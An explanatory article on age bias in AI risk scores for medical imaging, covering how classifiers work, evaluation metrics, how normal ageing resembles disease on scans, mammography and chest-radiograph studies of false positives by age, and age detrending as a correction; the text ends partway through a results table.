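# Age bias in AI risk scores for medical imaging

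## What is an AI risk score, and how does age show in a medical image?

An AI risk score is a number that a computer model gives to a medical image. Doctors read it as the likelihood that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Researchers have built such models for mammograms, chest radiographs, brain MRI scans, photographs of the retina and pictures of skin. Age bias is a pattern of error in which healthy older patients tend to get higher scores than healthy younger ones, so more of them have tests they do not need. Older patients also have more disease, so the pattern is hard to judge from the scores alone. Judging it takes some knowledge of how people build these models and what a healthy ageing body looks like on a scan.

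### From labelled images to a flag

An AI risk score usually comes from a neural network trained on a large collection of old images that someone has labeled diseased or healthy. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an image's pixels into a score *s* between 0 and 1. During training, a program feeds in an image, compares *s* with the label and computes a penalty, which is −ln(*s*) for a diseased patient and −ln(1 − *s*) for a healthy one. For a diseased patient, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The program then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the penalty, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

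Averaged over many patients, the penalty is smallest when *s* equals the actual share of diseased patients among images that look alike to the network, which is why people can read the output as a probability. The network can lower the penalty by using anything in the pixels that correlates with the label, including signs of age, and no step of training marks which part of the image shows the disease.

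Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks*, built a model of this kind from 43,754 head scans at two London hospitals. That was too many to label by hand, so three neuroradiologists labelled 5,000 written reports as normal or abnormal, and a text classifier learned from these to label the rest, with an error rate of about 5%. "Abnormal" broadly meant a finding that would lead to treatment or a case conference. For the final test, two neuroradiologists labelled 800 scans by looking at the images themselves. The team then simulated using the model to decide which of a year's outpatient scans radiologists should report first. The average wait for a report on an abnormal scan fell from 28 days to 14 at one hospital and from 9 to 5 at the other, while normal scans waited about five days longer.

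Someone has to decide which images in such a collection count as healthy. Wood and colleagues counted mild disease of the brain's small vessels as normal and moderate disease as abnormal, and about 88% of the model's mistakes involved findings that come in degrees like this. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) used a more typical set-up for chest radiographs, comparing 1,496 patients with an enlarged heart, or 3,033 with fluid around the lungs, against 8,000 whose images were labelled "No Finding". The diseased patients were on average five years older.

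In the last step, whoever runs the model picks a decision threshold and flags every patient whose score is at or above it. Doctors used thresholds long before AI. The cardiothoracic ratio, which dates from 1919, is the greatest width of the heart on a chest radiograph divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives 0.42 to 0.50 as normal, and a value above 0.50 may point to an enlarged heart. If doctors apply that same cut-off to patients of every age, it is a shared threshold.

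### Measuring a score on 1,000 patients

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and the numbers come out like this (they are invented, for illustration).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. More than half of the 170 flagged patients don't have the disease, even with an FPR of only 10%, because the group has nine times as many patients without the disease as with it. At a prevalence of 2%, the same sensitivity and FPR would yield 16 flagged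 patients with the disease and 98 without it.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 90 of the 100 diseased patients but flag 180 of the 900 healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The patients in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means the diseased patient scores higher in 81,000 of them. Random scores would give 0.5. Wood and colleagues' model reached 0.943.

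Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. For example, of 200 patients given a 10% risk, about 20 should have the disease. Calibration is separate from how well the scores rank patients. Halving every score from a calibrated model would leave the order of the patients, and hence the AUROC, unchanged, but every predicted risk would be half the correct value.

The AUROC within an age group depends only on how patients in that group are ranked, so it stays the same when all their scores shift equally. If every patient over 70 scored 0.1 higher, their ranking would not change, but healthy patients just below a shared threshold would now cross it. The chest radiograph model in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) had near-equal AUROCs for detecting enlarged hearts, 0.907 in patients over 40 and 0.912 in those 40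 or under. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, sensitivity was higher in the younger group, and flags were more often correct in the older group. A constant upward shift in older patients' scores would have raised their sensitivity, so the direction of the difference has to be checked for each model.

### What ageing does to healthy organs

The brain shrinks with age. Fujita, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term brain volume trajectories and lifestyle associations in cognitively normal adults*, followed 653 people in Tokyo with repeated MRI scans for an average of 11.5 years. Whole-brain volume fell by 0.24% a year in people in their 40s and by 0.44% a year in their 70s. As the tissue shrinks, the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, widen by 1.0% a year in the 40s and 2.5% a year in the 80s, according to *Characterization of Brain Volume Changes in Aging Individuals With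 Normal Cognition*. These are averages, and rates vary a good deal between people. Among Fujita's participants in their 40s, the tenth or so whose brains shrank fastest lost 0.46% a year, slightly more than the average for people in their 70s, and also had normal cognition.

White-matter hyperintensities, bright spots that mostly reflect damage to small vessels, also accumulate with age. de Kort, Vinke and colleagues (2024), in *Cerebral white matter hyperintensity volumes*, pooled scans of 14,876 people without dementia and found that the median volume of these spots doubles about every ten years. Few people over 70 have none. At any given age, about a quarter of people have at least as much as the typical person ten years older. Radiologists therefore consider a scatter of small spots normal in an old brain but abnormal in a young one. Wood and colleagues gave their network the patient's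 age alongside the scan so that it could also take age into account.

Arteries harden and take up calcium with age, and the calcium looks white on X-ray images. In *Arterial calcification at multiple sites*, which studied a Dutch sample with an average age of 69, 92% of the women and 93% of the men had calcium in the aortic arch, where the body's main artery, the aorta, bends above the heart. Among the 38,264 people in *Calcification of the abdominal aorta is an under-appreciated cardiovascular disease risk factor*, calcification in the abdominal part of the aorta rose sharply with age.

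Age changes the outlines of the heart, aorta and rib cage on a chest radiograph. MacPherson, Muthuswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Performance of Automated Prediction and Ranking of Patient Age*, trained an image generator to draw one imaginary patient at steadily older ages. The aortic arch widened, the heart sat lower and grew wider, and the rib cage narrowed somewhat. A wider heart and a narrower rib cage both raise the cardiothoracic ratio towards its cut-off of 0.50. Radiologists on the team agreed with these changes but also expected aortic calcium to increase, which the generator did not show.

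The lungs also change with age. Older lungs lose supporting tissue and can look over-inflated on a radiograph, and *Age-related lung structure changes by quantitative assessment* treats the overlap between this normal ageing and chronic lung disease as a clinical problem. *Geriatric Chest Imaging* reports a CT comparison in which 60% of the elderly participants, who were over 75 and had no symptoms, had a net-like pattern of fine lines at the edge of the lung, and 50% had thickened airway walls. *Aging Airways* shows a "normal" radiograph of an 87-year-old woman with a windpipe displaced to the right, calcified airway cartilage and hazy lines at the lung bases, none of which appear in the image of a 45-year-old beside it. Even a worn joint between the collarbone and breastbone can be mistaken for an abnormality, according to *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for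 lung pathology diagnosis*.

Breast tissue usually looks plainer on a mammogram as women age, because its density, the proportion of glandular to fatty tissue, falls. In *Mammo-AGE* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the Dutch women in the densest of the four standard categories averaged 46 years old, and those in the fattiest averaged 56.

The layer of nerve fibres that runs along the back of the eye towards the optic nerve thins with age. Glaucoma, a disease that destroys those fibres, thins the same layer. Sharma notes that glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye.

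### Estimating age from the image alone

These changes are regular enough for a network to estimate a patient's age from the image alone. *Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt, in which the network came within four years of the true age for 67% of standard standing radiographs. It estimated one 41-year-old's age as 56, and a radiologist who reviewed the image pointed to a winding aorta. It estimated the age of a 70-year-old with fairly clear lungs and a normal-sized heart as 50.

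Later models estimate age much more accurately than earlier ones, and more accurately than radiologists. MacPherson and colleagues trained a model on about 1.5 million radiographs, then asked three radiologists to guess the ages of 200 patients whose reports described normal images. The radiologists were off by 11.8 years on average, and the model was off by 3.5.

The same holds for other kinds of image. *Local and global patterns support medical imaging as a biomarker of ageing* (Mueller, Starck and colleagues, 2026) uses MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It trains its model only on volunteers with no recorded or self-reported disease, and fewer than one in twenty qualified. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) uses retinal photographs from the UK Biobank, then tests its model on Dutch participants. *Disentangling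 and Fusing Neurostructural and Vascular Ageing for Retinal Age Prediction* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina's layers in cross-section. It found that scans around the optic nerve became the more informative ones after about age 50. *Deep Learning–Based Estimated Pulmonary Biological Age From Chest Computed Tomography Images* estimates the biological age of the lungs from chest CT.

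| Image | Average error in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 2.5 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Whole-body MRI | 2.6 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Chest radiograph | 2.8 | MacPherson and colleagues |
| Retinal photograph | 2.9 (3.4 in the Dutch group) | Trofimova and colleagues |
| Chest CT | 3.6 and 4.6 at two outside hospitals | *Deep Learning–Based Estimated Pulmonary Biological Age From Chest Computed Tomography Images* |
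| Retinal layers (OCT) | 4.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Mammogram | 4.2 (5.0 and 6.1 on outside data) | Wang and colleagues |

The errors in these rows can't be ranked directly because the studies covered different age ranges. UK Biobank volunteers are mostly in late middle age or older, so a program that guessed the average age for everyone would miss by only 6.4 to 6.6 years in the MRI data. Zheng's participants ranged from 30 to 83, so an error of four years is more impressive than it looks, although the test covered only 76 people.

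In all these cases the goal was to predict age, but networks also learn to detect age when trained for other purposes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) covers three general-purpose image models, which turn a picture into a list of numbers (features) that other programs can use. It reports that a simple readout of those features on chest radiographs could tell age groups apart with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.85 and 0.90. The 0.85 came from DINOv2, a model trained on everyday photographs. Nearly any disease classifier built on such features could therefore use age, though a given classifier may not.

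### Disease now, or disease later

A risk score may estimate the chance that a patient has the disease now or the chance that the patient will develop it within a set period, such as five years. A biopsy or a specialist's examination can usually settle within weeks whether the patient has the disease, but only five years of follow-up can settle whether the patient develops it in that time. Wang and colleagues adapted their mammogram model once for diagnosis and once for future risk.

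Whether a score measures current disease or future risk changes what counts as an error. A woman of 72 with a clear mammogram may well have a higher five-year risk of breast cancer than a woman of 42, and a model that predicts future risk should give her the higher score. If the clinic reads that score as a sign of cancer today and calls her in for a biopsy, her result is a false positive.

Glaucoma screening shows how age can affect a risk score. A man of 45 and a woman of 78 have their eyes photographed, and neither has glaucoma. Her optic disc has changed in ways that are normal at 78 but look somewhat like the disease. The model gives him a score of 0.2 and her a score of 0.6. The clinic refers everyone who scores 0.5 or above, so only she goes to hospital for tests.

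## How much more often are healthy older patients flagged?

The most direct way to measure the effect is to run a model on images of people who turned out not to have the disease, because every flag is then a false positive. In one such test on mammograms, a commercial algorithm flagged cancer-free women in their 70s much more often than those in their 40s. Radiologists, by contrast, wrongly recall older women less often than younger ones. For chest radiographs, skin images and retinal images, false positive rates also differ widely between age groups, but the main study does not identify which group has the highest rate.

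### Mammograms from women without cancer

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial algorithm on the screening exams of 4,855 women. The exams used digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. None of the women was diagnosed with cancer or atypia (abnormal cells that can precede cancer) in the two years after the exam. Their median age was 54, and the team chose the sample to include large numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women.

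The algorithm, iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0, gives each exam two scores. The case score estimates the chance that a cancer is present now, and the risk score estimates the chance of one in the following year. The team used the thresholds iCAD supplies. AJMC's *Patient Characteristics Affect AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2024), a news report in a managed-care journal, reports that the case score's threshold was 49 out of 100 and that about 17% of the exams counted as suspicious.

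The team compared each age band with women aged 51 to 60. *Breast imaging AI algorithm influenced by patient characteristics*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists the odds ratios for both scores.

| Age | Case score (cancer now) | Risk score (cancer within a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 41–50 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 51–60 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| 61–70 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 71–80 | 1.9 | 7.9 |

The odds are the number of women flagged divided by the number not flagged, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Suppose the algorithm flagged 17 of every 100 women in the reference band. The odds are 17/83, or about 0.20. Multiplying these odds by 1.9 gives 0.39, or about 28 flagged women in every 100 aged 71 to 80. Multiplying the original odds by 0.6 gives about 11 in every 100 aged 41 to 50. The odds ratio of 1.1 for women in their 60s could easily be due to chance, so most of the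 rise in flagging by the case score comes at the two ends of the age range. The odds ratio of 1.9 is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.5.

The one-year risk score rises far more steeply with age than the case score does. The odds of being flagged were roughly 40 times as high for the oldest women as for the youngest. This increase is harder to call an error because older women get breast cancer more often, and a score for future risk should reflect that. The case score is therefore better evidence of age bias.

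Nguyen's team studied one version of one product at one hospital. Nobody in the sample had cancer, so the study can't show whether the algorithm also caught more cancers in older women. Yinhao Ren of iCAD is a coauthor, although the findings do not reflect well on the company.

The Radiological Society of North America's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) shows one of the false positives, from a 59-year-old woman with calcium in the blood vessels of her breast. The algorithm marked only the calcium and gave her case a score of 96.

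### Earlier surgery can look like an age effect

AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* describes a second study, in which a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared another product, Transpara, with radiologists on the same 3,183 tomosynthesis exams. The false-positive rates were almost identical, at 9.7% for the AI and 9.5% for the radiologists, but the two mostly flagged different women. Of the 541 false-positive exams, 233 were flagged only by the AI, 237 only by the radiologists and 71 by both. The women flagged only by the AI averaged 60 years old, and those flagged only by the radiologists averaged 52.

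These women also differed in medical history. Of those whom only the AI flagged, 37% had had breast surgery and 13% had a personal history of breast cancer, compared with 11% and 4% of those whom only the radiologists flagged. Surgery leaves scars and calcium behind, and older women have had more years in which to have it. Surgical history could therefore explain some of the eight-year age difference between the groups.

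Surgery has a large effect on Transpara. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists were using a later version of the product.

| Group | Average age | FPR at the highest risk category |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier surgery or biopsy clip | 60 | 2.7% |
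| Biopsy clip only (a tiny marker left after a needle biopsy) | 62 | 6.2% |
| Earlier breast surgery | 68 | 5.9% |

Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000 exams, so the extra flags did not reflect extra disease. The women with clips were only two years older than the women with neither, yet their FPR was as high as that of the surgery group, who were eight years older. This suggests that the physical traces of the procedure are the main cause of the doubling. Age may also contribute, because among women with surgery or clips, those the tool falsely flagged were about four years older than those it correctly cleared.

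Nguyen's team studied race and ethnicity, age and breast density, but not earlier surgery, so surgical history may also account for part of their figure of 1.9. Either way, a clinic that uses the same threshold for all patients sends more healthy older women for tests, but the remedy depends on the cause.

### Radiologists do better with older women

Radiologists' own results show the opposite pattern, with healthy older patients flagged less often. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, describes her team's analysis of more than 300,000 tomosynthesis exams from about 94,000 women at one academic centre between 2013 and 2019. The team counted an exam as a false positive if the radiologist found it abnormal and no cancer followed within a year.

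| | Women in their 40s | Women aged 80 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists called abnormal | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| FPR (100% minus specificity) | 9% | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 88.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 2.9 | 10.6 |

Sensitivity peaked at 91.7% for women in their 70s. The trends held after the team adjusted for race, breast density, earlier screening and which radiologist read the exam. Bahl notes that women who keep attending screening into old age may be healthier than those who stop, and that all the exams came from a single centre. AuntMinnie's *DBT leads to fewer false-positive results than mammography* covers a University of California, Davis, study of ten years of repeated screening, in which older women were also less likely to have a false positive.

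In Bahl's data, radiologists miss cancers less often and raise fewer false alarms in older women, so older breasts seem to be easier for them to read. If radiologists were only more willing to call an older woman's exam abnormal, they would catch a larger share of cancers but raise more false alarms. ProFound raised more false alarms in older women, but we can't tell whether it also caught a larger share of cancers without its sensitivity by age.

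Mammography AI seems to rank older women's exams better, as radiologists do. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on screening exams from three Swedish regions. All three had a higher AUROC in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. They also did best on the least dense breasts, which are more common in older women. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change the AUROC, so a model can rank older women well and still flag too many of them.

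Access to earlier mammograms may explain part of the contrast between AI and radiologists. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, took 120 Norwegian exams that two AI models had both placed in their top 5% of scores, although later screening rounds found no cancer. Two radiologists, who knew that none of the women had cancer, rated 93% of the exams normal when they could compare them with the women's earlier ones, and 58% when they could not. In about 70% of the exams, the models had marked only calcium deposits. A cluster of calcium that has looked the same for years is reassuring, but on a single image it can be hard to tell from an early cancer.

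Older women tend to have more previous mammograms on file, but this can't fully explain Bahl's trend, which remained after adjustment for earlier screening. The Norwegian programme invites only women aged 50 to 69, and Martiniussen and colleagues did not compare FPRs across ages, so their review has little bearing on women over 70.

### Chest, skin and retinal images at a shared threshold

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence outside mammography. The study built 133 simple classifiers on features from 13 publicly available image models, called encoders. Of the classifiers, 117 each detected one of 13 findings on chest radiographs, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Eight separated malignant from benign skin lesions, and eight detected glaucoma. The study used more than 700,000 images from ten public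 datasets.

For each classifier, the team chose the threshold that caught 80% of the diseased images in a separate set and applied it to everyone. They grouped the test patients by age: under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or over. The age gap in false positive rate (FPR) is the highest rate in any band minus the lowest. Some gap will always appear by chance, so the team resampled the patients 1,000 times to see how large a chance gap could be.

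| Images | Classifiers | Significant age gap in FPR | Significant age gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, all hospitals together | 117 | 117 | 101 |
| Chest, within hospitals | 117 | 116 | 64 |
| Skin | 8 | 8 (median gap 0.319) | 0 |
| Retina | 8 | 8 (median gap 0.423) | 0 |

For the median glaucoma classifier, then, there were 42 more false flags per 100 healthy eyes in one age band than in another.

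Lotfinia and colleagues name the race groups with the highest and lowest FPR, but they don't name the age bands in the paper or its supplement. Their figures therefore show that FPR differs a great deal by age at a shared threshold, but don't confirm that older people have a higher FPR. For glaucoma, an older band is more likely to have the highest FPR, since the nerve fibre layer thins with age in healthy eyes.

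The sizes of these gaps should also be treated with some caution, because they come from research classifiers that are simpler than a commercial product. A weak classifier has to flag many healthy people to catch 80% of disease, which leaves more room for a gap between age groups. The team recommends repeating the comparison with fully trained models at thresholds that clinics would choose. The eight skin classifiers also share the same test patients, as do the eight glaucoma classifiers, so eight out of eight is much weaker evidence than eight separate studies would be. Only one of the three skin datasets recorded age.

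On skin and retinal images, sensitivity differed significantly by age in all 16 classifiers, but AUROC did not differ significantly in any of them. A uniform shift in scores within an age band would produce this pattern. The evidence that AUROC is equal across ages is weak, though, because the retinal test set had only 268 patients aged 80 or over and could have missed a moderate difference in ranking.

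On chest radiographs, by contrast, AUROC differed by age in 101 of the 117 classifiers when the team pooled all the hospitals. Some of these differences arose because hospitals have different patients and different mixes of ages. When the team compared ages within hospitals, the number fell to 64. For race, the same step reduced the count from 40 to zero in each of the two hospitals that recorded it. Many classifiers are therefore worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in some age bands than in others, and moving the threshold for those bands would not fix this.

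The team also tried an untrained encoder with random weights. The skin and glaucoma classifiers built on it still had significant age gaps in FPR and sensitivity, and no other significant gaps. A random encoder passes on crude image properties, such as brightness and texture, and the classifier on top still learns from labelled images. Those properties probably reflect age, and if so, a better encoder would not be enough to remove the gaps.

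Age differences can also contribute to FPR gaps between other groups. Within hospitals, the FPR of chest classifiers differed significantly between patients with different health insurance in 116 of the 117 cases. But patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the radiographs under Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and only 28% under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. When the team compared insurance groups within the same age band, 18 classifiers still had a significant gap. The drop is partly because the groups within each band are smaller, which makes chance gaps larger. The median gap shrank only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054.

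### Missed disease in younger patients

If scores rise with age, a single threshold for all ages that flags too many healthy older people will also miss disease in younger ones. A 30-year-old and a 75-year-old with equally severe pneumonia might score 0.4 and 0.7, and at a threshold of 0.5 the model would flag only the older patient.

Early work on chest radiographs concentrated on missed disease. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that models more often classified patients with a finding as having none if they were younger, female, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. The models had a "no finding" output, so a missed disease counted as a false positive on that output.

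Two groups replied in 2022. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that patient groups differ in how common disease is and how accurate their labels are, and that either difference could distort a comparison of missed diagnoses. Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers should account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to group membership. Glocker and colleagues then resampled their test sets to even out race, age and disease prevalence, and some of the differences in error rates between race groups shrank. Most of this dispute concerned race, but the objections apply equally to age, because younger patients in a hospital dataset have less disease than older ones, and possibly different diseases.

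Not all chest models err in this direction. The OPAL model for enlarged hearts, for example, was more sensitive in younger patients. The direction seems to depend on the finding being detected, the dataset and the threshold.

The evidence that AI gives lower scores to disease in younger patients is more consistent in mammography. Schurz and colleagues set each AI system's threshold to match radiologists' cancer detection in women aged 40 to 49, then applied it to the whole screening population. The overall FPR was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high as with a threshold set on a representative sample, because the systems needed a much lower threshold to match the radiologists in younger women. When the team used only women aged 70 to 74 instead, the threshold was higher and the overall FPR fell by 11% to 26%. A hospital that tunes its AI on one age group and uses it on another will therefore get a different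 number of false alarms than it planned for.

### Images with little or no evidence

Few studies of other kinds of image compare errors by age. Lotfinia and colleagues reviewed 22 published studies of how models perform in different patient groups. Nine gave usable numbers, and only one of those compared age groups, in models that detect pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT. Across ten versions of the model, the AUROC gaps between four age bands ranged from 0.015 to 0.056. All of these gaps could be due to chance, although the smallest band had only 75 patients. The study had no usable figures for FPR or sensitivity by age. The one mammography study among the nine had usable comparisons only by race.

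Neither the ten datasets that the team used for its own classifiers nor the nine published studies include brain MRI. The evidence on retinal images covers only glaucoma, in a single dataset. In mammography, Nguyen's oldest age band stops at 80, but the women in Bahl's study were still attending screening after that age.

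## Why can normal ageing look like disease to a classifier?

Ageing and disease often change the same parts of the body in the same direction. For example, Alzheimer's disease and healthy ageing both shrink the brain, and glaucoma and ageing both thin the eye's nerve fibre layer. A classifier that relies on measurements like these tends to give healthy older patients higher scores, even if it has learned nothing about age. Researchers have examined this cause most closely in brain MRI, where they have also tested a simple correction.

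### A worked example

Suppose a model reads a single measurement from each scan, such as the width of the ventricles, and the measurement *x* follows this invented rule:

*x* = 0.5 × (decades after age 60) + 2 (if the patient has the disease) + noise

The noise represents ordinary differences between people. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The clinic flags everyone whose *x* is 1 or more.

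Healthy 60-year-olds have an average *x* of 0, so the clinic's threshold of 1 is one standard deviation above their average, and the clinic flags 16% of them. Healthy 80-year-olds have an average *x* of 1, which equals the threshold, so the clinic flags half of them.

| Age | Average *x*, healthy | Average *x*, diseased | FPR | Sensitivity | AUROC within this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 16% | 84% | 0.92 |
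| 70 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 93% | 0.92 |
| 80 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 98% | 0.92 |

The AUROC is the same at every age because ageing adds the same amount to healthy and diseased patients. When we subtract the value of a random healthy 80-year-old from that of a random diseased 80-year-old, the ageing part cancels out. The difference averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.41 because both values contain noise, and it is above zero 92% of the time. The calculation is the same for 60-year-olds.

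FPR rises by 34 percentage points between ages 60 and 80, but sensitivity rises by only 14 points, because most diseased 60-year-olds are already above the threshold. Likewise, all 117 of Lotfinia and colleagues' chest classifiers had a significant age gap in FPR, but only 69 had one in sensitivity. This difference may be partly statistical, since most findings are uncommon and there are fewer diseased images in which to detect a gap.

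Many of those classifiers also had age gaps in AUROC, which a uniform shift can't explain. Such gaps appear when the disease is easier to see at some ages than at others. If the disease added 1.5 instead of 2 to *x* at age 80, the AUROC at that age would drop to 0.86.

### Why matching patients by age isn't enough

Researchers often try to keep age out of a classifier by matching, or choosing healthy controls about as old as the patients. This prevents the classifier from learning that patients tend to be older, which is a separate cause of age bias. But the measurement itself can still change with age.

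Suppose we train the model in the worked example on equally large healthy and diseased groups. Half of each group is 60 and half is 80, so both average 70. The threshold that makes the fewest errors is 1.5. At that threshold, the model wrongly flags 7% of healthy 60-year-olds and 31% of healthy 80-year-olds. It also misses 31% of diseased 60-year-olds and 7% of diseased 80-year-olds. The healthy people it wrongly flags are 76 on average, and the diseased people it misses are 64.

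Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, found this pattern in MRI scans of 80 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 79 healthy controls from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study. The patients averaged 75.7 years old and the controls 75.8. The team trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, on the amount of grey matter at each point in the brain. They trained it on half the people and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

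The classifier correctly classified 83% of people. The patients it missed were significantly younger than the controls it wrongly flagged, even though patients and controls overall had almost the same average age. Only 27 people were misclassified, so the size of the age difference is uncertain, but a larger study later found the same pattern.

Dukart and colleagues also cite work by Franke and colleagues, who estimated people's ages from MRI scans and overestimated the ages of patients with mild Alzheimer's disease by about ten years. So a brain with early Alzheimer's looks like an older healthy brain, and a classifier can confuse the two.

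In a second analysis, Dukart's team compared the grey matter of the healthy controls with that of three groups of 25 patients, whose average ages were 69, 76 and 82. The three groups scored similarly on tests of thinking and memory. Without correction for age, the youngest patients showed no significant loss of grey matter, while the oldest showed losses across much of the brain. But many of the regions that seemed damaged in the oldest patients also shrink with age in healthy people.

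After the team corrected for age, the result reversed. The youngest patients had the most widespread grey matter loss, and the oldest had much less. Comparing each group of patients with controls of its own age gave a similar result. Before the correction, the damage to the younger patients' brains was hard to see because the healthy people in the comparison were older and had lost some grey matter too.

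### Age detrending

Dukart and colleagues corrected for age with a method called age detrending, which subtracts from a measurement the change that ageing causes in healthy people. For each point in the brain, they fit a straight line to the data from the healthy controls:

grey matter = *a* + *b* × age + error

Here *b* is the change in grey matter per year of age, which is negative wherever the brain shrinks. They then use the same *b* to correct the value for every person, whether patient or control:

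corrected grey matter = grey matter − *b* × age

In the worked example, *b* is 0.05 per year. To keep the numbers easy to read, we can subtract 0.05 × (age − 60) instead of 0.05 × age, which shifts everyone's result by the same constant. Healthy people then average 0 at every age and diseased people average 2. With the threshold at 1, FPR is 16% and sensitivity is 84% for all ages. For 80-year-olds, this lowers FPR from 50% to 16%, which benefits healthy people, but it also lowers sensitivity from 98% to 84%, so more diseased people are missed.

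The team fitted the line only to controls, because a line that included patients would mix the effects of ageing and disease. Suppose that in the worked example all the healthy people were 60 and all the diseased people were 80. The healthy people would average 0 and the diseased people 3. A line through both groups would rise by 0.15 a year, three times the true effect of ageing. Subtracting it would give both groups an average of 0, removing the difference due to disease as well as the difference due to age.

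Estimating the effect of age from patients alone would also cause errors. In Dukart's data, younger patients had lost more grey matter than older ones at the same stage of dementia. The change with age among patients therefore partly reflects how the disease differs between younger and older people, and subtracting it would remove some of the signal the classifier needs.

Detrending raised the classifier's accuracy from 83% to 85%, cutting errors from 27 to 24. The missed patients and the wrongly flagged controls no longer differed significantly in age. Across 60 random splits of the data, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.2%. In a stricter version, where the people used to fit the line were never the people corrected, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, so the gain didn't come from fitting and testing on the same controls.

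Overall accuracy is a poor guide to age bias. In the worked example with matched groups, the best shared threshold gives an accuracy of 81%, and detrending raises it to 84%. Detrending also lowers the FPR in healthy 80-year-olds from 31% to 16% and raises it in healthy 60-year-olds from 7% to 16%, so it mostly changes which people the model misclassifies.

The method also works on other kinds of brain scan. In *Study of the Influence of Age in 18F-FDG PET Images*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied it to PET scans that show how much glucose the brain uses. They measured how glucose use varied with age in 255 healthy people in Shanghai, then used that slope to correct scans of 262 healthy people and 50 Alzheimer's patients from ADNI. In the patients, glucose use in the regions most affected by age became more closely related to dementia severity after the correction. The test was fairly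 demanding because the slope came from a different country and different scanners.

### A larger test with 637 people

Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues (2015) looked more closely at the people whom a classifier gets wrong in *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease*. They used scans of 297 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 340 healthy controls from ADNI and the European study AddNeuroMed. The patients' average age was 75.7 and the controls' was 75.0. Software measured the thickness of 34 regions of the brain's surface and the volume of 21 deeper structures, and a statistical classifier combined these 55 measurements into a score. The team flagged everyone who scored above 0.5.

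The measurements that best separated patients from controls included those of the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe. Dukart and colleagues found that these regions also shrink with age in healthy people. The classifier therefore relied most on structures that both ageing and Alzheimer's disease affect.

Falahati and colleagues compared three versions of the classifier. One used the raw measurements, another used those measurements plus the person's age, and the third used detrended measurements.

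| | Raw | Age as an extra input | Detrended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (100% minus FPR) | 90.9% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| Controls wrongly flagged | 31 | 26 | 24 |
| Their average age | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Average age of the other controls | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Patients missed | 54 | 55 | 51 |
| Their average age | 73.3 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| Average age of the other patients | 76.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

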